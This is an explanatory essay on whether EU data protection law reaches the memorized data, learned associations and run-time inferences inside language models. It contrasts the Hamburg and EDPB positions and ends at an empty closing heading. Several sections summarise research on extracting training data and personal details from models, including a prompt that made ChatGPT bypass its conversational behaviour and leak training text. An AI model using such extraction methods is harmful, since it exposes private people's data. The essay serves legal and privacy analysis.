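# Could data protection law restrict what frontier AI models are permitted to represent internally?

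## Data protection law and what a language model holds

Data protection law governs when and how organizations may collect, keep and use information about identifiable people. The main such law in Europe is the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, which has applied since May 2018. Large language models are programs that produce text. Developers train them on enormous quantities of writing, much of it from the web and a good deal of it about real people. Some of that writing can be recovered from the finished model, and a model can also infer things about a person that nobody wrote down.

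The GDPR's duties are easy to picture for a database, where a clerk can find a person's row and correct or delete it. A language model has no such rows, so it is unclear whether the law applies to anything inside the model. Whether the law forbids what is there is a separate question.

### What the law covers

In a fictional example, a woman named Anna posts under her own name on a patients' forum in 2016. A doctor has just diagnosed her with Crohn's disease, a chronic illness of the gut, and she wants to know how other people manage it at work. Some years later a company copies the forum, along with millions of other web pages, to train a language model.

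Anna's post is personal data, which the GDPR defines as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". The information must both relate to a person and concern someone who is identifiable. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, notes in its glossary that the person must also be living.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the national regulators agree common positions, has tried to define both halves. Its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, released for consultation in July 2026, list three ways in which information can relate to a person. It can relate to them by its content, as Anna's post does. It can relate to them by its purpose, as the value of a house does when officials use it to set the owner's taxes. It can also relate to them by its effect. For example, a taxi firm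 might collect location data to plan better routes, but the same data show when each driver takes a break.

The EDPB describes identifying someone as distinguishing them from others in a given context, which makes it possible to treat them differently. This does not require a name. On a street where many people wear black suits and many walk dogs, only one person may be doing both. If Anna had posted under a nickname, her town, age and job might still have identified her. The test considers every means of identification that someone is reasonably likely to use, and information is anonymous if the chance of identification is insignificant, even if it is not zero. The result can also depend on who holds the information. If a hospital sends excerpts from patient files to an independent research institute, the hospital may be able to identify the patients when the institute cannot. The same excerpts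 are then personal data for the hospital and anonymous for the institute.

This definition is under negotiation. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed narrowing it. White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (October 2026) that the member states want to keep it as it stands. The European Parliament had not yet settled its position at that time.

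Because Anna wrote about her health, her post is also special category data, which has more protection. The Data Protection Commission's *Special Category Data* gives the full list: racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, health, and sex life or sexual orientation.

The law applies to "processing", which covers almost anything a company can do with data. Copying the forum, leaving the copy untouched on a disk, and deleting it all count as processing.

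Responsibility falls on the controller, the person or body that decides why and how to process the data. A language model is neither a person nor an organization, so however independently it operates, the duties stay with whoever builds or runs it. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), another July draft, apply this to the collection of training data. A developer that hires a contractor to copy websites on its instructions will generally be the controller. If a developer obtains a ready-made dataset, it is responsible for its own use of the data, and the original collector is responsible for the collection. The GDPR also covers companies outside the Union when their processing relates to offering goods or services to people in the Union or monitoring their behaviour there.

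### What a controller has to justify

Under the GDPR, every act of processing needs one of six legal bases: the person's consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, or the legitimate interests of the controller or a third party.

Developers can rarely rely on consent for scraped text. They have no relationship with someone like Anna, and the EDPB says explicitly that putting something on an open web page is not consent to scraping. A site's failure to post a robots.txt file, the usual notice telling automated visitors to keep out, is not consent either. Private developers therefore tend to rely on legitimate interest, which has three conditions. The interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real; building a conversational assistant can qualify. The processing must be necessary, so there must be no less intrusive method that works equally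 well. And the interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh the developer's interest. Most of the argument is about this last condition, because the weighing depends on how private the data are, what could happen to people as a result of the processing, and whether they could reasonably have expected it.

Processing special category data is forbidden unless one of ten exceptions applies, and the controller needs that exception as well as a legal basis. One exception covers data that the person has "manifestly made public". The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) points out that the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, looks at whether the person intended, by a clear affirmative action, to make the data accessible to the general public. Anna was writing to fellow patients, so whether the exception covers her forum post would depend largely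 on whether the forum was open to all and whether she understood that it was.

The same opinion recalls a stricter holding that if a company collects data in bulk and cannot separate the sensitive items during collection, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition. Read literally, that would cover nearly every large scrape of the web. The EDPB's scraping draft allows some leeway, only case by case, for sensitive data that a developer collects incidentally despite technical and organizational measures to keep them out.

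A controller with a valid basis still has to follow certain principles. Three matter most for language models:

- **Purpose limitation.** A controller must collect data for specified purposes and may not go on to use them in an incompatible way. If the forum's owner decided to train a model on the posts, it would have to ask whether that is compatible with running a support group.
- **Data minimization.** The data must be limited to what the purpose requires. The EDPB accepts that this does not rule out training on very large volumes. It does expect developers to filter, for example by stripping out phone numbers and by skipping sites whose whole structure revolves around sensitive material. A patients' forum would be an obvious candidate.
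- **Accuracy.** Data must be correct and, where necessary, up to date. Suppose a later test shows that Anna has coeliac disease and never had Crohn's. Her post is now wrong about her. The EDPB extends the principle to a model's output wherever the developer expects that output to include personal data.

Anna also has the right to ask whether a company is processing data about her, to get a copy, and to have errors corrected. She can demand erasure on certain grounds, such as that the company no longer needs the data or processed them unlawfully. If the company relies on legitimate interest, she can object, and it must stop unless it shows compelling grounds that override hers. The company normally has a month to respond.

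These rights have limits. For instance, the right to erasure does not apply where the processing is necessary for freedom of expression. Another limit in the GDPR could matter a good deal for models. If a controller has no need to know who people are, and can show that it cannot tell which data are Anna's, her rights to access, correction and erasure do not apply unless she supplies details that let it find her data.

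The law is demanding, but it allows organisations to hold personal data if they can justify doing so. A hospital's patient files are among the most sensitive personal data, and the hospital keeps them lawfully under an exception for medical care. If regulators found personal data inside a language model, the developer would have to justify holding the data and deal with requests from people like Anna. The presence of the data would not in itself make the model illegal, but if the justification failed, Anna could demand erasure on the ground that the processing was unlawful. If the model contained no personal data, the GDPR would place no duties on the developer for keeping it, although the developer would still have to justify the scraping and the training separately.

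### Weights, activations and training

A language model is a neural network: many layers of simple units, each passing numbers on to the next layer. Every connection between units has a number attached, its weight. A unit takes the numbers coming in, multiplies each by the weight of its connection, adds up the results and puts the sum through a fixed function. In symbols,

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

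where the x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights, b is one more adjustable number and f is the fixed function. The result, a, is the unit's activation. With inputs of 1 and 2, weights of 0.5 and −0.1, and b at zero, the sum is 0.3. A common choice of f passes positive sums through unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so here the activation is 0.3 as well.

Software splits text into words or pieces of words and replaces each one with a list of numbers, which the network takes as input. The network then outputs a probability for every piece that could come next.

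The weights start out random, and training sets their values. The training software feeds the model a stretch of real text, say "the doctor told me I have", and compares the model's probabilities with the word that followed. If that word was "Crohn's" and the model gave it a probability of one percent, the software calculates how each weight contributed to that low probability and adjusts them all very slightly, so that "Crohn's" would get a little higher probability next time. It then moves on to the next stretch of text and repeats this an enormous number of times. Later rounds of training, often on example conversations, turn the text predictor into a usable assistant. In its opinion, the EDPB similarly describes training as adjusting the weights until they capture the relationships between inputs and outputs.

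When training ends, the developer fixes the weights, a large file of numbers that is the same for every user. The developer can copy this file to thousands of machines or publish it for anyone to download. By contrast, the model computes activations afresh for each input, and they depend on what the user has just written. The software may keep some activations during a conversation to avoid recomputing them, but they are normally temporary.

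Training on Anna's post changed a vast number of weights by tiny amounts, and millions of other texts changed the same weights. No part of the weights file is labelled with her name. Lawyers disagree about the legal consequences, and the EDPB says they depend on the model.

### Three things "represent" can mean

Researchers say that a model represents something when its weights or activations carry information about it. This definition is too broad for legal purposes because it covers three different situations.

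The model may have memorized Anna's post. Memorized data are training content that someone can recover from the model, word for word or nearly so. For example, a user might type Anna's full name and the opening words of her post, and the model would supply the rest. This information is about Anna, and it is stored in the weights and in every copy of them, even if she has never used a chatbot.

The model may also have learned, from Anna's post and thousands like it, that people with Crohn's disease tend to mention flare-ups, name certain medicines and worry about long journeys without a toilet. This learned association is also stored in the weights, but it is not tied to any one person, and it would be practically the same if the developer had left Anna's post out of the training data. Models also rely heavily on such associations to give sensible answers to medical questions.

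The model may also draw conclusions about Anna when she uses it herself. Years after her post, she asks a chatbot what to eat during a flare-up, whether her employer may ask why she was off sick, and how to take refrigerated injections on a plane. She never names her illness, but the model may infer that she probably has Crohn's disease. It may include this in its answer or use it to shape the advice without mentioning it. This is a run-time inference. Engineers use "inference" for any running of a trained model, but here it means only a conclusion about a particular person. The inference exists in the activations and disappears with them unless it is carried into an answer, a log or a stored user profile. It may be wrong, since Anna could be asking on behalf of her brother.

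The model makes the run-time inference by combining learned associations with what Anna types, so the inference does not depend on the memorized post. The model could do the same for someone who had never posted online. The EDPB similarly notes that developers often design models trained on personal data to draw inferences about people other than those whose data was used in training. Deleting every trace of Anna's post would therefore not stop a chatbot from inferring her illness. Removing the associations might stop it, but would also remove some of the model's information about Crohn's disease.

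Memorized data, learned associations and run-time inferences each raise a different legal question. The first is whether weights that can reproduce Anna's post contain her personal data. If they do, the developer needs a legal justification for keeping and copying them and has to act if she asks for erasure. The second is whether a pattern about nobody in particular can be personal data, given that it was learned from people's posts and that a model can apply it to a person. The third is whether a conclusion about Anna's health is already personal data when it exists only as activations that nobody reads. If it is, the law must also settle what justifies the company running the chatbot in letting the model form that conclusion.

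## How a model comes to memorize facts about people

Whether a model's weights contain Anna's personal data depends first on whether training stored her post in them. Researchers have studied this mostly by trying to extract training text from finished models. Their findings on how much models memorize range from almost nothing to entire books, partly because the models differ and partly because researchers define "memorize" differently.

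Memorized data are in a model's weights, where nobody can look them up. Memorization is therefore different from a chatbot's memory feature. KC, Neekhra and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Disclosure* that such a feature keeps notes about a user where someone can find and remove them.

### What counts as memorized

The most common definition of memorization is based on whether a model can complete text from its training data. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) calls a string extractable if the model produces it exactly when prompted with the words that came just before it in the training data. In the paper's example, the training data contains "My phone number is 555-6789", and the number is extractable if it is the model's most likely continuation of "My phone number is". Researchers usually require an exact match of 50 tokens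 (words or pieces of words), which is roughly 25 words.

This test gives the model one try, in which it picks the most likely token at every step. Chatbots normally pick tokens partly at random, in line with their probabilities, so the same prompt can give different answers and a user can ask again. In *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) show a passage that the one-try test misses because the correct token ranks second at a single point. When tokens are picked partly at random, the same model produces the whole passage 16.2% of the time. They therefore ask how many tries someone would need for a given chance of success.

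Suppose that someone prompts a model with the opening of Anna's post, and that the model gives each of the next 50 correct tokens a probability of 0.9. The chance of getting the whole passage in one try is

p = 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005, or about 0.5%

The chance that n tries all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one of 1,000 tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99

A short program that repeats the prompt a thousand times would almost certainly produce the passage, even though a single try would almost certainly miss it. The chance of success depends heavily on the probability per token. At 0.99, a single try works 60% of the time, but at 0.5 it would take about a quadrillion tries on average. Whoever runs the program must also recognize the right answer among hundreds of wrong ones. This is easier for a phone number, which they can call, than for a paragraph about an illness.

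Membership inference tests only whether a particular record was in the training data. The tester already has the record and checks whether the model assigns it an unusually high probability compared with similar text that wasn't in the training data. The tester learns only a yes or no, but even that can be sensitive. KC and colleagues note that if a hospital trained a model on its patients' files, knowing that someone's record was among them would reveal that the person was a patient.

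A model can also memorize a fact without memorizing the text that stated it. It might answer "Crohn's disease" when someone asks about Anna's health, yet be unable to reproduce a line of her post. *SoK* (2023), a survey of the field, treats verbatim text and facts as separate kinds of memorization, and notes that a model that has memorized a sentence has also memorized the fact in it. *TRAP* (2026) tests for memorized facts using invented files on job applicants. The researchers train a model on the files, then have it fill in an applicant's details without seeing the file.

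The GDPR protects information about Anna however it is worded, so a test for exact wording can miss legally relevant information. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) describes a 2022 experiment in which a filter blocked every verbatim copy of training text, but the model still produced memorized information in slightly altered form. Testing for facts is harder than testing for exact wording, because a model may guess correctly without having memorized the fact. If Anna's surname is Berg, a model could reasonably guess that her email address is "anna.berg" at a large mail provider.

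### Why some passages stay in the weights

*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) describes an early large-scale extraction of training data from GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on web pages. The researchers had the model generate 600,000 text samples and used several measures to pick out those that looked memorized. They inspected 1,800 and, with OpenAI's help, confirmed that 604 contained verbatim training text. Of these, 46 came from outside the news and named individuals, and 16 gave a private person's contact details. In one case the model produced someone's full name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number.

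Some of the recovered text had already disappeared from its original web page, so a model might still hold Anna's forum post even if she deleted it after the scrape. A model can also combine memorized fragments into a false claim. One sample described a real murder but named the killer as a man who had died in an unrelated shooting.

In a 2022 study, Carlini and colleagues examined what makes a model likely to reproduce a passage from its training data. They used GPT-Neo, a family of four models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters (the weights and other numbers set during training). The models' training data, an 825-gigabyte collection called The Pile, is public, so the researchers could take passages from it and see which ones the models completed.

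Repetition had a large effect. The models rarely completed passages that occurred only a few times in the training data, but the 2.7-billion-parameter model completed 53.6% of those that occurred 100 times. When a passage occurs once, it makes a small change to the model's weights, and training on the many other texts mostly undoes it. When the passage occurs a hundred times, the changes add up.

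Larger models also memorized more. They have more numbers to adjust, so they can fit the unusual details of one passage without making their predictions for others worse. A tenfold increase in size raised the share of extractable passages by 19 percentage points in a sample weighted towards repeated text. To check that the larger models were not just better at guessing, the researchers gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which had trained on different data. GPT-2 completed 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size.

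The model also completed more passages when given longer prompts. The largest model completed 33% of the passages when given 50 tokens and 65% when given 450. "I finally got my diagnosis" could begin thousands of posts, while several hundred tokens of real text may fit only one. The need for long prompts makes an attack harder, because a stranger is unlikely to have 450 tokens of a private document. It also makes an audit harder, because an auditor without the document cannot find what the model memorized from it. The next section takes up the legal question of whether such a long prompt is a means "reasonably likely to be used".

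When the researchers sampled at random, without favouring repeated text, the rates were much lower, and they estimated that at least 1% of The Pile was extractable from the largest model. Removing duplicates before training reduces memorization. In one set of models, it cut the extractable share from 3.6% to 1.2% for passages with fewer than 35 copies. It did not help with passages that occurred hundreds of times, probably because it missed some near-copies.

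A model is less likely to memorize Anna's post if it appeared only once. However, some forums quote the original message in every reply, so a popular post can occur dozens of times on a single page, which can be enough for a model to memorize it. In the GPT-2 study, Carlini and colleagues found a web page that repeated the same links many times. The full-sized model could reproduce every link that occurred at least 33 times, while the smallest version could reproduce none without extra hints.

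### Chatbots and whole books

The later training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot can hide memorized data. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) tried the usual extraction methods on the model then behind ChatGPT and recovered almost no training data. They then found a kind of prompt that made the model drop its conversational style and produce training data about 150 times as often. For $200 in fees, they recovered more than 10,000 different passages, which they checked against nine terabytes of public web text. Of the 15,000 outputs they examined for personal information, 16.9% contained real details from that web text, such as phone numbers and email addresses.

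The trick was specific to that model, and the researchers gave OpenAI 90 days' notice before publishing. Their result still shows that a chatbot's ordinary behaviour is poor evidence of what its weights contain. Even the completion test missed most of the text they had already extracted. When they took the 1,000 longest extracted passages and gave the model the true text leading up to the last 50 tokens, it finished only 3.5% of them exactly. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) proposes measuring what a model tends to reveal separately from what it can reveal, by comparing its outputs with its entire training set.

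Open-weight models, which anyone can download, allow more exact measurement because a researcher can read the probability of each token directly instead of sampling thousands of answers. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) did this in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* for 14 models and 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers had used for training. They moved through each book about ten characters at a time, calculated the probability that the model would produce the next 50 tokens given the previous 50, and counted a passage as extracted if that probability was at least 0.1%.

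The researchers ran the same test on books published after the models were trained, to make sure they were not counting lucky guesses. In one 2025 novel, every passage except the copyright notice and some popular quotations was at least a trillion times less probable than the threshold. A passage that clears the threshold therefore almost certainly came from the training data, and the model could only have stored it in its weights.

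Most models had memorized little of most books. The largest exception was Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, released in 2024. From this model, Cooper and colleagues could extract only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from Books3, but nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*. It had memorized the first *Harry Potter* book so thoroughly that they could regenerate almost all of it from the opening few words. By contrast, they could extract less than 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel whose author was suing Meta.

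A low average is therefore weak evidence about any particular book or person. Famous novels are an extreme case because people quote and copy them all over the web. The closest human equivalent would be a politician or someone at the centre of a big news story. A patient who wrote one post would more likely resemble an obscure book, but a single memorized sentence could be enough to reveal her illness.

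### How much a model can store

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured storage capacity by training small models on random strings of tokens. Random strings have no grammar or patterns, so a model can predict them better than chance only by storing them. Their information content can also be calculated exactly. Each string had 64 tokens, each chosen from 2,048 possibilities, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. The models stored small collections completely, but as the collections grew, the total amount stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

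The paper's example of a modern model has 8 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens, which it puts at about 7 terabytes. If the same capacity applies,

8 billion × 3.6 bits ≈ 29 billion bits ≈ 3.6 gigabytes

3.6 gigabytes ÷ 7,000 gigabytes ≈ 0.05%

That is about one bit for every 520 tokens. Text compresses well, but even if a model packed it ten times more tightly, it could keep only about half a percent of its training data. Other estimates of capacity are lower. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate of 2 bits per parameter for facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.8 in its own test on random data. By any of these estimates, a model like this cannot contain a copy of most of its training data.

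The finding that at least 1% of The Pile was extractable can be consistent with a capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter. At that capacity, the 6-billion-parameter model could store 2.7 gigabytes, or a third of one percent of the collection. But a passage that occurs 500 times needs storing only once and counts 500 times in a random sample. Predictable text, such as lists of numbers and standard licences, also takes up very little space.

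This ceiling is much less reassuring about short facts. A name and a phone number might take 50 bytes, so 3.6 gigabytes would hold 72 million such pairs if the model stored nothing else. The calculation rules out wholesale copying, but Anna cannot use it to find out whether the model kept her post.

Morris and colleagues also trained models on real text, after carefully removing duplicates. When the data exceeded the models' capacity, the models memorized less of each text and relied more on general patterns. With enough data, they completed passages they had never seen about as often as passages from their training set, so the apparent extractions could be explained by those general patterns. Membership inference also fell to chance level for the average record. Real training sets are less thoroughly deduplicated, and an average result is weak evidence about a record that appears many times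 or is very unusual.

### Email addresses and phone numbers

Personal details are common in training data. *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout* (2026) found substantial numbers of birthdays, email addresses and home addresses in C4, a widely used collection of web text, even though its makers had filtered it. The paper also reported prompting Meta's Llama 3.2 for such details and concluded that leakage was a real risk.

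Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, are more sceptical. They tested models with up to 13 billion parameters in 32 languages, using names, email addresses and phone numbers from the models' public training data. When given the 100 tokens before each item, the largest model reproduced 1.08% of the email addresses and 0.23% of the phone numbers.

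They then checked how much of each answer was already in the prompt. The average overlap was about 90% for the email addresses that the model got right, compared with 50% for the ones it got wrong. Many of the correct phone numbers followed a fax number or an extension that differed by only a digit or two. In cases where the prompt contained less than half of the answer, the success rate fell to nearly zero in every language. Prompts built around a person's name did even worse, recovering 0.06% of email addresses from the largest model. Most of the correct answers to these prompts across the models were Gmail addresses that could be derived from the name. Membership inference did little better than chance.

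This is good evidence that models of this kind do not retain most people's contact details. The count may be slightly low, because excluding easy guesses also excludes any memorized address that resembles its owner's name. The researchers respond that the model assigned about the same probability to easy addresses whether or not they had been in the training data. A more serious limitation is that they tested only the outputs of fairly small models and did not examine the weights or try more specialized attacks.

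The results are compatible with the 16.9% that Nasr and colleagues reported for ChatGPT in 2023. That figure is the share of outputs, under an attack, that contained someone's details, whereas Luo and colleagues measured the share of known details that they could recover. A model that had memorized only one person in a million could still produce that person's phone number repeatedly. It could also invent a plausible number that belongs to nobody. For this reason, *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026), a test of seven models on the emails of the collapsed energy company Enron, treats separating real details from fabricated ones as a key challenge.

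Companies often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a smaller collection of their own data, such as customer files. The model can memorize this new data too. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) found that how often a personal detail occurred was a poor predictor of whether a fine-tuned model would memorize it. Extraction rates also varied considerably across seven languages. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on patient records therefore cannot rely on tests of the original model, or assume that a detail is safe because it occurs only once.

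### Facts without an address

In a model, many weights contribute to each fact, and each weight contributes to many facts. A tiny artificial network with two weights shows how this can work:

output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Let the inputs (1, 1) stand for Anna and (1, −1) for a man named Ben. An output of 3 means Crohn's disease and an output of 1 means asthma. If both weights start at zero, training could settle on w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 1, which gives the right answer for each of them:

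Anna: 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3

Ben: 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1

Neither weight is specific to Anna, because setting either one to zero makes both her answer and Ben's wrong. To change Anna's output to 0 and leave Ben's at 1, someone would have to change both weights, to 0.5 and −0.5. A real model has billions of weights, and nobody has a list of the facts that depend on them.

The network does store information about Anna, since anyone who enters (1, 1) gets her diagnosis. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (Nolte, Finck and Meding, 2025) compares models to JPEG, MP3 and ZIP files, which can contain personal data even though a person cannot read them directly. The comparison works well for passages that someone can extract, but less well for the rest of the training data. Unzipping a ZIP file recovers everything that went into it, while a model reproduces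 only a small part of its training data, mixed with invented material, and a reader without the original often cannot tell the two apart.

Because memorized text has no address in the weights, it is hard to find out what a model holds. A successful extraction test shows that the weights contain the passage, but a failed test doesn't show that the passage is absent, because the tester may have used too short a prompt or too few tries. The developer has much the same problem when Anna asks for a copy of her data, because it has no record to look up.

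Correcting a fact is also difficult, though not impossible. Nolte and colleagues used an existing editing tool on GPT-J, the 6-billion-parameter model from the 2022 experiments, to change the surname it gave for the US president. The edited model gave the new name when they repeated the original prompt, and an unrelated answer stayed the same. But when they used a related prompt, the model gave the old name.

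## Whether a model's weights are personal data

Regulators disagree about whether memorized data make a model's weights personal data. If the weights are personal data, a company needs a legal basis for storing the model, copying it and publishing it for download.

Two European authorities gave conflicting answers in 2024. In July, the data protection authority of the German state of Hamburg concluded that language models contain no personal data. In December, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) concluded that they can, and that regulators have to examine each model separately.

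### Hamburg's argument

The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection's discussion paper *Large Language Models and Personal Data* begins with how software cuts text into tokens. In its example, a common tokenizer cuts the sentence "Mia Müller hat gelogen" (Mia Müller has lied) into pieces such as "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". None of the pieces is specific to her. The last piece of "gelogen" also occurs in "personenbezogen" (relating to a person).

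Training then sets the relationships between tokens. For example, after "Mü", the token "ller" is more likely than "he", which would make "Mühe" (effort). Hamburg regards this as a pattern in the German language, not as information about anyone called Mia Müller. It argues that such patterns no longer refer to specific individuals because a model draws them from the training data as a whole.

The legal part of the argument depends on the words "relating to" in the GDPR's definition of personal data. Hamburg reviewed what the Court of Justice had accepted as personal data, including IP addresses, a candidate's exam answers, the details in a legal memo on a residence application, and vehicle identification numbers. All of these point to a particular person or to something that belongs to one. A token does not, and in Hamburg's view neither does a statistical relationship between tokens. Information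 that doesn't relate to anyone isn't personal data, regardless of who might be able to identify a person from it.

Hamburg's data protection authority accepts that researchers have extracted personal details from models, but doubts that this makes the weights personal data. Some matches between a model's output and its training data could be coincidence. The Court of Justice also disregards ways of identifying people that are illegal or take disproportionate effort, and Hamburg thinks extraction attacks may be both. They require expertise and time, and the attacker needs the original training data to check the results. Hamburg points out that the $200 Nasr and colleagues spent on extracting data from ChatGPT covered only the queries. Deliberately bypassing a developer's safeguards might also be a crime under German law.

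Hamburg's data protection authority concludes that merely storing a model is not processing personal data. On this view, a person could request access, correction or erasure for a chatbot's inputs and answers, but not for the model's weights. Denmark's data protection authority had taken a similar view in 2023, comparing a model to a statistical report that contains only aggregate results.

### Objections to Hamburg's argument

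The argument about tokens would also wrongly imply that Anna's original forum post is not personal data, since a computer stores the post as a series of numbers and no single letter of it is about her. The information is in the sequence, so the relevant question is whether the weights can reproduce that sequence.

The "Mü" and "ller" example also leaves out most of what a model does. A model calculates the probability of each token from all the tokens before it, not just the last one. For a passage of tokens t₁, t₂, t₃ and so on,

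P(passage) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × P(t₃ | t₁, t₂) × …

where the bar means "given". Suppose that a model reads "In 2016, Anna Berg found out that she had" and gives "Crohn's" a probability of 0.9. When a tester puts a thousand other names in the same sentence, the average probability is 0.002. General patterns in language and medicine can account for the 0.002. They cannot explain why the probability is 450 times higher for Anna Berg. The weights must contain something specific to that name.

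Hamburg also rejects the comparison between a model and an encrypted file, because no key restores all of the training data. This is correct, but a model can still contain personal data if only some of the training data is recoverable, just as the patient files that survive a fire are still personal data.

In reply to Hamburg and Denmark, Nolte and colleagues argue that the format of information is irrelevant under the GDPR, and that inaccurate information about a person can still be personal data. They also point out that users can type a name into a language model and get details about that person, which they can't do with a statistical report. This seems to be the best answer to Denmark's comparison of models to statistical reports. Their experiment, in which they edited the surname that a model gave for the US president, supports the claim that weights store facts about people, but a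 result about a president is a poor guide to what weights store about someone like Anna.

Nolte and colleagues conclude that some models are themselves personal data, so that even uploading one to a public platform requires a legal basis. They acknowledge that developers would find this hard to comply with, but argue that the difficulty is no reason to decide that the law doesn't apply, and that it would be better to adapt the legal consequences.

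In *Algorithms that Remember* (2018), Michael Veale, Reuben Binns and Lilian Edwards argued that some models could count as personal data because they are vulnerable to two kinds of attack. In membership inference, an attacker works out whether a person's data were used to train the model. In model inversion, someone who already has some information about a person uses the model to work out more. The authors compared such a model to pseudonymized data, which identify people only when combined with additional information kept separately. The GDPR treats pseudonymized data as personal data, at least for whoever has the additional information. Their argument covers only models that are vulnerable to these attacks, so applying it requires testing each model.

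### The EDPB's test

The Irish Data Protection Commission asked the EDPB for an opinion in September 2024 because the national regulators had no common position. It asked whether a finished model trained on personal data always falls outside the definition of personal data, and the EDPB answered that it does not.

It first identified models that can never be anonymous, because their purpose is to provide personal data from their training. One example is a model fine-tuned on recordings of someone's voice to imitate that voice. Another is any model designed to answer questions about a specific person with personal data from the training set. The scope of this second example is unclear. A strict regulator might say that it covers a general chatbot, because developers want the chatbot to answer correctly when someone asks who the prime minister is and so designed it to do this.

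For all other models, the EDPB reasoned that information from the training data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters as mathematical objects, which may look nothing like the original text but still retain its information. Information can relate to a person even when its encoding hides the connection, and software may be able to reveal it. In the EDPB's view, a model is not anonymous if someone can obtain information about people in the training data by means reasonably likely to be used. This includes information that is inaccurate because the model inferred it statistically.

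The Hamburg data protection authority asked whether any component of a model refers to a person, whereas the EDPB inferred what a model contains from what someone can extract from it. The extraction research fits the EDPB's approach better, because a passage can be recoverable even though no individual weight refers to anyone.

The EDPB considers a model anonymous only if two things are both insignificantly likely:

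- that someone could extract personal data about people in the training data directly from the model, including by probabilistic methods
- that someone could obtain such data by querying the model, whether or not they meant to.

This must be true "for any data subject", so a low average is not enough. A model whose training data mention 100 million people fails the test if it has memorized recoverable details about just 100 of them.

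Output filters can help stop people from extracting personal data through queries, but they may do nothing against someone who has the weights, so the EDPB wants regulators to consider direct access to the model as well. Regulators may demand less testing for an internal model that only employees can use than for one open to an unknown number of people. Passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks the developer tried. The EDPB also puts the burden of proof on the developer. If a regulator cannot confirm from the documentation that the developer took effective measures to make the model anonymous, it can find a breach of the duty to demonstrate compliance.

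The opinion does not analyze how the rules on special category data apply to models, although it restates the general prohibition on processing such data. A regulator could therefore use the opinion to decide that a model contains Anna's diagnosis, but would find little in it on whether an exception allows the developer to keep the diagnosis there. The opinion also leaves out automated decisions about people, the reuse of data for a new purpose, impact assessments, and the duty to design systems with data protection in mind. Its test covers only people whose data the developer used in training, so being able to guess a stranger's illness from general patterns does not make a model fail.

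National regulators must take the EDPB's opinion into account, but it does not bind the courts. The EDPB also expected that its views would need revisiting as the technology changed.

### How much effort counts

The phrase "means reasonably likely to be used" comes from the GDPR's preamble. Hamburg and the EDPB both rely on *Breyer* (2016) to interpret it. In that case, German federal websites had recorded their visitors' IP addresses, which only the internet providers could match to customers. The Court of Justice held that the addresses could be personal data for the website operators too, if they had a legal way to get the missing details from the provider, for example after a cyberattack. A method of identifying someone doesn't count if the law prohibits it, or if it takes so much time, money and labor that the risk of identification is insignificant.

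The EDPB's factors for judging whether a model's weights are personal data include the nature of the training data, the setting in which the developer releases the model, what else a person trying to identify someone may know, the cost and time identification would take, and the technology available now and in the foreseeable future. Regulators also have to consider people who were never supposed to have access to the model.

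The cost of extracting a passage can vary enormously, even within the same model. In the earlier example, a model gave each of 50 correct tokens a probability of 0.9, and a thousand tries were almost certain to produce the passage. With a 50-token prompt, those tries would use 100,000 tokens and cost about ten cents at one dollar per million tokens. At a probability of 0.5 per token, the average cost at the same price would be more than a hundred billion dollars. Extraction is clearly a reasonable means at ten cents and clearly not at a hundred billion dollars.

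Long prompts make extraction much easier, but they are harder to classify. Someone who has several hundred tokens of Anna's post already knows much of what it says, so for most private documents a long prompt is probably not a reasonable means of learning about the person. It could become one if part of the text survives somewhere. If Anna deletes her post but another patient's reply still quotes the first half, a reader could give that half to a model and perhaps recover the rest.

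Hamburg's point about checking the results is serious for strangers, but Anna's colleague might need much less confirmation. If the colleague knows that Anna often goes to the hospital and the model names a bowel disease, the two pieces of information support each other.

The argument from illegality is weaker for open-weight models. A person who runs a downloaded model on their own computer does not need to break into anything, and may not face any safeguards. Hamburg also notes that developers often respond to a new attack by improving their protections. They can do this for a chatbot they run, but they cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. A released model that resists every known attack could therefore fail the test years later, when someone finds a better attack.

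### Personal data for whom

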